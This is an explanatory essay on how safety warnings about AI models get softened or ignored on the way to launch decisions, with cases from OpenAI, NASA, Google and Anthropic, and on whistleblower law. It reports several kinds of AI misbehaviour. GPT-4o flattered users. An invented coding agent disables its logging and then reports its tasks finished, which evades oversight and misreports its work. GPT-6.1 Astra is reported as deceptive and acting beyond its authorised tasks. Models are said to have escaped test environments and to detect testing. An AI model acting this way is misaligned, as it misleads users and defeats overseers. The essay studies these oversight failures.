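| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the thumbs-up signal has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the flattering reply scores higher when

0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*

which means when *w* is above 0.375. Two changes that each add 0.2 to *w* would be harmless separately, but together they would make the model a flatterer.

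Some staff had warned earlier that relying too heavily on user signals could make the model unsafe, according to extracts from the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Engineers kept relying on those signals because GPT-4o was so popular. The warning was considerably more specific than a feeling that something was off, because it named a cause and a consequence.

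### Four checks and a missing test

Before releasing an update, OpenAI put it through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to launch |
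| A/B test | A small group of users' ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff in conversation | Some thought it felt off |

None of the formal evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made their work part of the release process. The company tested for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) but used those results more to track progress than to block releases, so even a bad sycophancy score might not have stopped the launch.

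The A/B test couldn't make up for the missing evaluation, because it partly measured whether people gave answers a thumbs-up, which the new training signal had rewarded. If users like flattery, a more flattering model will do better in the test, so the good result was weak evidence that the training had gone well.

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained about the flattery and began trying to provoke it. One asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal.

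Late on Sunday the company tried to reduce the problem quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but didn't mention that any testers had been uneasy. It disclosed the testers' reaction in its second post and called the launch "the wrong call". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critique written after the second post, called the explanation in the first "paper thin".

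### Two accounts of the warning

In the second post, OpenAI says that some expert testers had indicated that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, it says, because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users who had tried the model had responded well.

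Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a fuller account seven months later in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the investigation, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers had made many candidate versions and put a handful through A/B tests. The clear favourite was one staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

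HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said it had concluded that HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

These accounts agree that testers were uneasy and that OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. They are harder to reconcile on whether anyone identified sycophancy before the launch. The newspaper describes the Slack channel before the decision, but doesn't date the channel. Perhaps the team discussed sycophancy among themselves and reported only an odd tone. They may also have named the problem in the channel but not in whatever formal record OpenAI searched when it wrote that nobody had "explicitly flagged" it. Or OpenAI may have understated in its post what its managers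 had heard.

Later retellings have made the warning stronger. The Decoder, summarising the investigation, wrote that the Model Behavior team "warned against the release". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report only that the team thought HH felt off, which is a criticism of the model but not necessarily advice to delay it.

### Did the testers soften it?

If the testers told managers only that the model felt slightly off, they gave a hint. A manager could easily take that hint as a matter of taste, especially when it came from people whose job is to judge tone.

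But nobody has published the testers' exact words. OpenAI's sentence puts only "felt" in quotation marks, so "slightly" may be the company's word. The newspaper also paraphrases, and its version doesn't include "slightly". The description of over-the-top validation is far more specific than a hint. If managers heard that description, the testers had stated the problem plainly. Any softening then came later, when someone passed the message on or wrote the public post.

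Even an accurate transcript might not show whether the testers were being polite or were unsure. They had good reason to be unsure, because they were judging a new version by its manner, and users in the trial apparently enjoyed it.

They could have reduced that uncertainty without a finished sycophancy test. A tester might have told managers, "I gave it twenty bad business plans and it praised fourteen. The current version praised five. Please hold the launch while we test this properly." If the two versions were equally prone to flattery, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 1% of the time. A check like this takes an afternoon and gives managers a figure, rather than an impression, to compare with their other figures. The public accounts don't show whether anyone tried it, or whether testers had the time.

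### Did the managers discount it?

The evidence that managers discounted the warning is stronger, because OpenAI describes them doing so. They weighed the testers' unease against the numbers and decided to go with the numbers. In Pandolfo and her colleagues' terms, this was either "declining" or "dismissing", depending on how seriously the managers considered the concern. A blunter warning might have changed their minds, but it would still have been an opinion that conflicted with the data.

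The managers' mistake was partly about what the data meant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic. Users like 90% of the sycophantic updates and 70% of the others. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of the sycophantic updates and 20% of the others. If the two reactions are otherwise independent, the odds that an update is sycophantic when users like it and testers don't are

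(1 ÷ 9) × (0.9 ÷ 0.7) × (0.6 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.43

or a probability of 30%. On these numbers the users' approval slightly increases the suspicion. Now suppose a manager wrongly assumes that users would like only 20% of sycophantic updates. Replacing 0.9 with 0.2 gives a probability of about 9%, so the manager thinks this update is no riskier than usual.

One can reasonably defend the managers. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and nobody outside the company knows how often testers had felt uneasy about a version that turned out fine. If that happened with nearly every update, their unease was weak evidence of a problem. An update is also easier to reverse than a take-off, and OpenAI reversed this one quickly. But about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many of them.

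The managers also seem to have had options short of cancelling the update, such as asking the testers for examples or waiting a few days for a rough sycophancy test. No emergency forced the release that week. OpenAI doesn't mention these options and presents the decision as a choice between launching and withholding.

It's also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI writes only "we decided". Hill and Valentino-DeVries say Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but they don't say who gave the final approval. It isn't public how many testers objected, whether any asked for a delay, or whether the person who approved the launch heard from them directly. Fear of contradicting a senior manager could have played a part, but neither account contains evidence of it.

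OpenAI's choice of replacement after the withdrawal suggests that clearer warnings would have had limited effect. The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman said publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. By then the company knew about the problem without having to interpret hints, and it accepted some sycophancy in exchange for better performance.

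### What OpenAI promised

In its May post OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. If OpenAI keeps that promise, a tester's impression alone can stop a release. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try models early, and explain the known limitations of even minor updates.

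OpenAI soon added sycophancy tests. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, reports scores on a prepared set of conversations, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. A model trained against such a score may learn to score well without becoming less sycophantic, so the results from real conversations are more convincing. In early trials, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

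In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 again with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new test sets, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI has also kept its promise about minor releases at least once, in *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which gives safety results for a routine revision of ChatGPT. It reports publicly on sycophancy less regularly. The safety chapter of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has a section on simulated mental health conversations but none headed "sycophancy", though OpenAI may still test for it.

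Sycophancy remains common in long conversations. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models on 390 scenarios designed to draw it out, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of them. Across all the models, 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a test that stops at one answer would miss most of them. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prioritise accuracy cut its failure rate to 3.1%, but raised it from 0.9% to 15.5% on a separate set of 110 scenarios in which the user deserved some validation. A model's sycophancy score could therefore improve while its tone became needlessly cold, and an experienced tester might notice the coldness first.

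### Whether an impression can now stop a launch

OpenAI now appears to let concerns about a model's behaviour delay its use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes new alignment evaluations, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and limits, and which could block even the company's own staff from using it. OpenAI introduced them as part of stricter safeguards for a model with exceptional hacking ability. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that later in September 2026 the company cancelled that model's release because it had deceived and acted without permission. Neither example shows that a tester's impression would be enough to delay a model without a failed test.

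The release of GPT-6.2 in November 2026 is a closer parallel to April 2025. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers found the models got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped tasks too soon and gave confusing answers, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI thought that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. In a post quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Altman conceded that the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

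This launch doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise. The company had promised to weigh impressions, so it could still overrule them, and most of these complaints were about usefulness. Mowshowitz's objection was more serious because he also thought Astra seemed "pretty misaligned" and was too good at pleasing AI graders.

The commercial pressure that favoured HH remains. When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company gave paying subscribers the old model back. To Vima reports that OpenAI finally set GPT-4o's retirement for February 2026, partly because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. In October 2025 Turley wrote to all employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A tester who thinks the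 next model is too eager to please may again be objecting to the version that best meets the company's target for daily users.

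## How concerns about AI models weaken on their way to a decision

A researcher at an AI company may never speak to the executives who decide whether to launch a model, whereas in a cockpit the person who reads the fuel gauge sits within arm's reach of the person who decides. The researcher writes up a worrying test result, a team lead summarises it, someone else condenses several summaries into a risk report, and executives read all or part of that report before a launch. Each writer can weaken the warning, intentionally or not.

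### One test result in four documents

Suppose a company tests a coding agent, a model that does programming tasks on its own, on 400 tasks. In 12 of them, the agent switches off the program that logs its actions, then reports the task as finished. Nine of the 12 are among the 50 longest tasks. A researcher suspects a bug in the logging program, but a colleague, Ana, has read the agent's reasoning and thinks it was avoiding being watched. The details and wording of this example are invented.

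| Document | Wording | What the writer has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's note | "Logging was off in 12 of 400 runs, 9 of them among the 50 longest. Might be a bug in our setup, though Ana doesn't think so. I'd be a bit hesitant to let it run unattended until we've checked." | Some urgency, because a request to wait has become a personal preference |
| Team summary | "Agent disabled logging in 3% of runs, possibly because of a setup bug. We're looking into it." | The pattern in long tasks, Ana's dissent and the advice to wait |
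| Risk report | "In rare cases the agent interfered with logging, probably because of a known bug. Overall risk: low." | The figure, and the fact that nobody has checked the explanation |
| Release decision | "No blocking issues." | The incident |

Only the researcher softened anything out of politeness. The team lead's 3% is correct, but it understates the problem on the longest tasks, where the rate was 9 in 50, or 18%. Customers may buy the agent mainly for those tasks. The risk report changed "possibly" to "probably" without new evidence, perhaps because nobody had disputed the cause in writing, which made it look settled.

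Losses like these can happen without carelessness. Suppose each of the three people who write after the researcher keeps each part of the warning that reaches them 80% of the time. Any one part, such as the advice to wait, then has a 0.8³ ≈ 51% chance of reaching the end. If the parts are independent, the chance that all four (severity, confidence, dissent and proposed action) arrive is 0.51⁴, or about 7%.

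Doubt also adds up in a way that summaries hide. If five teams each report a problem that has a 10% chance of being serious, each can honestly write "probably fine". The chance that at least one of the five is serious is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

again assuming independence. An executive who reads "probably fine" five times is unlikely to come away thinking that the odds are close to even.

Copying one sentence into all four documents would have prevented most of the damage: "Don't run it unattended until we've checked the logging bug; Ana thinks it isn't a bug." Executives could still have launched the model, but only by rejecting specific advice.

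### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Shortening alone doesn't explain why the bad details disappear first. The MUM effect, the tendency to keep mum about undesirable messages, is a partial explanation. Rosen and Tesser (1970) named it in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*. In their experiment, students learned of a telephone message telling another participant to call home about either good or bad news. The students passed on less of the message when the news was bad, even though they had not caused it and did not know the recipient.

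In *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News* (1987), Bond and Anderson tested whether people hold back bad news because delivering it feels unpleasant or because of how they will look. Students had to give another person the result of that person's intelligence test. They were slower to report a failure than a success, but only when they believed the other person could see them. That suggests the delay was partly a display of sympathy for the listener.

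These experiments differ from work at an AI company because the bad news concerned the recipient personally and nobody's job depended on it. A researcher whose project is behind schedule has a stronger motive to keep quiet than a student with a phone message. Someone whose job is to find faults in models may have a weaker motive, because finding a fault is a success. If Bond and Anderson are right about visibility, written reports might also reduce the reluctance to pass on bad news, though a manager who reads a report usually knows who wrote it.

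The MUM effect makes it plausible that summaries lose bad news faster than good news, but it doesn't show how much they lose. No published study appears to have measured this by following safety findings through an AI company.

### Columbia, 2003: a request refused and a message never sent

The space shuttle programme had the same kind of chain, and investigators later published what people at each level had written. About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

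Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, helped lead the team that assessed the damage to Columbia while it was in orbit. The engineers wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003), Rocha asked in an e-mail on 21 January, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" Managers did not pursue the request.

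The next day he drafted a stronger message. It began with "in my humble technical opinion" and called the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He wrote that damage in the worst place could present grave hazards. He admitted that the team might not reach a confident answer even with pictures, but said it certainly wouldn't without them. He showed a printout to a colleague but never sent the message. He later told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

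Rocha's draft is close to an ideal warning because it states his doubt and his urgency separately and asks for one specific action. His worry was partly misplaced, since he wrote about heat-resistant tiles and the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the wing's leading edge. Photographs might still have revealed the hole, so a doubtful warning can propose the right check even when it is wrong about the details.

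Nobody can say whether sending it would have changed anything. His earlier e-mail had asked for the same thing, using the word "beg", so at least part of this failure was that managers turned down a plain request. The Board also found that managers wanted the engineers to show a mandatory need for the pictures, which the engineers could hardly do without seeing the damage. A requirement like that defeats almost any doubtful warning, however well worded.

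The team's findings then lost detail as they moved up to management. One slide's title said the test data indicated "conservatism", which sounds reassuring. Near the bottom, in smaller type, the engineers noted that the foam was far outside the range of those tests. Its volume was about 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches in the test data. After a manager summarised the analysis aloud for the mission's management team, the chair restated it as no safety-of-flight issue. The Board concluded that key explanations and supporting information tend to drop out as an analysis moves up a hierarchy.

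### Google's Bard, 2023: a recommendation that disappeared

Google's staff were blunt about Bard, the chatbot that Google released in March 2023 and later renamed Gemini. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that one tester had called it a "pathological liar" and another had found that its advice on scuba diving could lead to serious injury or death. A third wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw that message.

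Two staff who reviewed products for risk also advised against the release. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for such reviews, overruled their evaluation. The New York Times article *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, 2023) reported, citing two people, that Gennai had edited the document, removing the recommendation and playing down the severity of the risks.

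Gennai disputed this. She told the New York Times that reviewers weren't supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to consider. She told Bloomberg that the decision hadn't been hers alone, because a group of senior managers had considered the analysis and approved a limited launch with safeguards and disclaimers.

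The two sides agree more than it seems, since Gennai's explanation also implies that a recommendation did not belong in the document. A longer list of risks may be a weaker warning than a short one that includes the advice "don't launch". Without that advice, the senior managers would have had to work out for themselves how worried the reviewers were.

Whether the managers overruled anyone depends on what they knew. If they had heard that the reviewers opposed a launch, they rejected a plain warning, as managers are entitled to do. If they saw only the list, the warning had weakened before it reached them. They may have read the "worse than useless" message, but a post that thousands of colleagues can read is easier to dismiss as office grumbling than a formal recommendation is.

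### Claude Opus 4.6: the five who gave worrying answers

In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Under Anthropic's safety policy, that ability would call for stricter precautions. The model had already reached the top of most of the automatic tests, so the tests could no longer rule the ability out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff, according to its *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026).

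The main result was that none of the 16 participants believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools. But five had at first given answers that suggested it could. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

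Anthropic had a reason to ask, because several of the five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with the belief that the model could replace a junior colleague. One such answer was that it probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Following up on conflicting answers is ordinary good practice, and the survey would have been worse without it.

Anthropic describes following up only the answers that would have counted towards the threshold. This is a weakness because it misses anyone who answered "no" by mistake. Suppose that four of the 16 think the model qualifies and 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. The survey then records six "yes" answers, three of them mistaken. If the company questions those six people, it removes the three mistakes and reports that three people think the model qualifies, when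 the true number is four.

A follow-up question may also put pressure on an employee, even when the person asking is friendly. An employee who is contacted by the company about an unwelcome answer can guess which answer would be more convenient. There is no evidence that this happened here, and "more pessimistic views upon reflection" could equally describe honest second thoughts. Pressure and second thoughts look the same in a report, but they would have been easier to tell apart if someone outside the company had questioned all 16.

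Unlike the company in the invented example, Anthropic published the change of answers, so readers could judge it. It also warned that assessments like this would become much more ambiguous. The survey mattered less than the criticism suggests, because Anthropic had already committed to writing a report on the model's potential for sabotage, the main safety document required if the model crossed the threshold. But the summary figure was still misleading by itself, because "none of 16" conveys more confidence than "none of 16, after we went back to five of them."

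### Two resignations in the autumn of 2026

People who resign have less reason to soften what they say. Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first stage of training models, left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought both were racing towards AI that improves itself and becomes far more capable than people.

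Coxon's evidence was narrower than his wording suggested. In *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, Mills (2026) reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. Coxon expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". The two statements are consistent if he considered the race itself irresponsible. But the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes his alarm to what he saw in three years at "the lab", which suggests that he had watched Anthropic for much longer than four months.

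He gave up his shares in Anthropic to speak, leaving two months before they would have vested. That is stronger evidence that he was sincere than that he was right. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, which he was criticising just as sharply.

Neither Fortune nor Mills mentions any warning that Coxon gave to managers before he left, so outsiders can't tell whether he stayed silent, softened his concerns or was overruled. According to Stanciuc, Coxon argued that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. If he was right, people understood the concern and decided that stopping alone would be worse, so the concern had not weakened along the way.

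The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supports that reading. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". These statements are hard to describe as mitigated speech. But Hubinger was giving a personal view, and Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune carried. The company had recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

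Within a month, David Robinson had left OpenAI. He had been one of the writers of the third document in the chain. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that OpenAI, rushing from one launch to the next, was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

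He complained more about how the company worked than about any single model. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and he thought the inevitable failures were becoming more dangerous. He wanted AI companies to copy airports and nuclear plants, where layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that he didn't think new rules alone would be enough.

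华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of the essay, describes a monitoring system that raised an alarm about a model in training. Nothing shut the model down, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. The retelling is sensational and may be imprecise. If it is roughly right, the warning was unmistakable rather than softened by tact, but nobody had connected it to an action.

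OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. This response addresses the safeguards the staffer found lacking but not his complaint about the pace of launches.

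The news coverage doesn't describe what Robinson had argued inside OpenAI either. In his position he could presumably reach senior managers, and he doesn't appear to have accused anyone of watering down his reports. But each safety report covers only one model, so a worry that the company is launching models too quickly may have no obvious place in any of them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a warning that stopped a launch

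Days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

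So a worrying result can reach the people in charge of an AI company and persuade them. This one had advantages that the testers' unease in April 2025 lacked. It came from tests that the company had designed in advance to measure the problem, and the company had standards to compare the scores with. Much as with a "Mayday fuel" call, nobody had to judge how worried a colleague sounded.

The comparison was also with earlier models, and a relative claim is easier to defend than an absolute one. "This is worse than the last one" is harder for a manager to dispute than "this might be dangerous".

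OpenAI may have had other reasons to be careful that month. Over the summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems, and Coxon's post had reached more than 100 million people overnight. A failed launch would have been unusually embarrassing. The wait was also short, because OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Keverenge reported. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether OpenAI would have stopped a launch over the same scores a year earlier, or if it had no successor close behind.

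The shelved model and Robinson's resignation need not conflict, because a company can respond properly when a model fails a test and still move too fast to discover what its tests miss.

### Where the cockpit comparison fails

The most obvious difference is that the cockpit crews had seconds or minutes, while a researcher may have weeks or months. The extra time should help, because the researcher can repeat the test, consult colleagues and write a careful note. But it also leaves the researcher without a clear deadline. At Portland, an engineer could have divided the fuel by the burn rate to find out when it would be too late to speak. A researcher who hears "we're looking into it" in March can reasonably wait until April, and can just as reasonably accept the same answer then. This makes the two-challenge rule hard to apply, because it depends on a moment when the reply has plainly become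 inadequate.

The risk of misalignment also can't be calculated the way remaining flight time can. Everyone on United 173 could have agreed that 3,000 lb of fuel meant thirteen minutes, whereas Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal judgement, and an equally informed colleague could say 1% without miscalculating. Managers who reject a warning about a model may therefore simply disagree with it. A researcher's "might" is also more likely than a first officer's to express real doubt, so teaching researchers to sound certain would make their warnings less accurate.

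Even a good test result can mislead. Coxon and Robinson both pointed out that models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them and may behave differently in use. A fuel gauge can stick, but its reading doesn't depend on whether an inspector is watching.

It is easier to trace how a warning weakened in an AI company than in a cockpit, because written records can cover months instead of half an hour of tape. A company can keep the researcher's note, the summary and the risk report, and anyone with access can compare them to find where "possibly" became "probably". Rocha's unsent message is known only because he wrote it down. But most companies keep such documents private, and people who expect a court or a journalist to read them may hedge for legal reasons rather than out of politeness.

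Commercial pressure may be the largest difference between cockpits and AI companies. Airlines face it too, and the KLM captain was worried about his crew's legal hours, but a captain who takes off without clearance risks his own life. An executive who launches a flattering chatbot gains users, while the harm falls mostly on other people. The gravest AI risks endanger executives as much as everyone else, but companies also have rivals to consider, which a captain deciding whether to land does not. On Coxon's account, companies haven't stopped despite the danger because each expects a rival to carry on.

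This limits what plainer speech can achieve. At Portland, a captain who had understood the thirteen minutes would almost certainly have turned back, since he had nothing to gain by running out of fuel, but a manager at an AI company can understand and believe a warning and still have a reason to launch.

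## Reporting channels, legal protection and outside assessors at AI companies

An employee who has warned managers about a model without changing their minds can drop the matter, resign or tell somebody else. A flight engineer had almost nobody else to tell, but employees at AI companies can go to the board, regulators or, since autumn 2026, outside assessors working in the companies' offices. Employees who do so may face retaliation.

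### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The terms became public in May 2024, and Altman backed down, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) recounts. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. Employees who leave can still lose unvested shares, as Jacob Coxon did in 2026.

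On 4 June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

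They argued mainly that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not illegal. A person with a doubtful warning may be unable to show that anyone broke a rule, or even that the danger is real.

The following month, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's contracts had discouraged staff from talking to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. The company replied that its policy protected the right to make such disclosures, and published the policy that October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a December 2025 overview, questions how much of this was public relations.

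### Where an employee can take a concern

OpenAI's staff can raise concerns with their manager, human resources or the legal team. Since April 2024 they have also had a 24-hour Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI said in 2024 that its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle suspected breaches of law or policy, and that some cases may reach the board's audit committee. Those teams are well placed to investigate a person, but it is less clear that they can judge whether a model's odd behaviour is dangerous.

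OpenAI expanded the policy in January 2026. The current version treats "AI Safety Concerns" separately from misconduct and explains in a separate passage how the company handles them. An employee can therefore report a worry about a model without accusing a colleague, which makes the report a smaller imposition in Brown and Levinson's sense. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), calls the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish such policies and had given OpenAI detailed advice on the previous version, so it was partly judging the response to its own suggestions.

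Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on severe risks. Under the 2024 version of that policy, anonymous reports went to the executive responsible for it, and Anthropic promised to investigate them. A researcher who only finds a test result worrying has no breach to report, so the general forum seems the natural place to raise it. Anthropic later published a fuller policy on reporting breaches. AIWI found it unclear how the newer policy fits with the company's rules on other concerns, and how far it covers research partners and workers who aren't employees.

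Google DeepMind is harder to assess because it doesn't appear to have published a policy of this kind. Google tells staff in its general code of conduct to report suspected violations, and it forbids retaliation, but this is little help to someone whose concern is about a model rather than a colleague. Private policies were normal until recently. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed them for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI had a public policy, but Anthropic's was still private.

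A channel is useful only if staff know about it and trust it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. That is plausible, but AIWI campaigns on the issue, and "many" could mean a tenth of employees or most of them.

Anonymity helps with fear of retaliation, but it suits a doubtful warning less well than a report of misconduct. Someone reporting a forged document can attach it and say no more, but a colleague who hears that a model "felt off" needs to ask what it did, how often, and compared with what. A good anonymous system allows these questions, but each answer makes the reporter easier to identify. If only three people ran the test, the reporter has little anonymity even before answering.

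### What the law protects

Drew notes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that American federal rules already forbid companies from retaliating against employees who report wrongdoing. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act add protections specific to AI, and a proposed US federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further.

| Law | Status | Who it protects | What they must believe |
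|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | With reasonable cause, that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53's rules |
| EU AI Act, through the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive | Covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | On reasonable grounds, that their information about an actual or potential breach is true |
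| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in the Senate in May 2025; Congress had not passed it by the end of that year | Employees and contractors | Reasonably, that there is an AI-related breach of federal law, a serious security lapse, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |

None of these laws requires the employee to be right, but they differ in what the employee may be unsure about. SB 53 counts a model evading its developer's control as a possible route to catastrophe. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The invented researcher whose coding agent sometimes switched off its logs wrote that this "might be a bug", and would struggle to show reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger on that scale.

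The "specific" requirement may be harder to meet than the "substantial" one. Strong evidence of a one-in-ten chance that a model will help someone make a weapon could well qualify. A vague sense that the model is hiding something probably wouldn't, although vague impressions are often the earliest warnings. The law has been in force for less than a year, so courts have had little time to decide which warnings qualify.

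The EU rules may suit this researcher better. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so launching the agent without investigating its logs might be a breach, whether or not the cause turns out to be a bug. The directive covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen, and it still protects someone who makes an honest mistake. But it doesn't protect the researcher for reporting something the Act allows, however serious the concern.

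Neither law would clearly have helped the testers who disliked OpenAI's April 2025 update. Flattery isn't the kind of catastrophe SB 53 defines, and employees who judge a chatbot's tone may not hold jobs the law covers.

Many of Google DeepMind's researchers work in London, where British law applies instead. A 1998 law protects workers who report a danger to somebody's health or safety, if they reasonably believe that the danger is likely and that reporting it is in the public interest. The law isn't specific to AI, but the danger doesn't have to be catastrophic.

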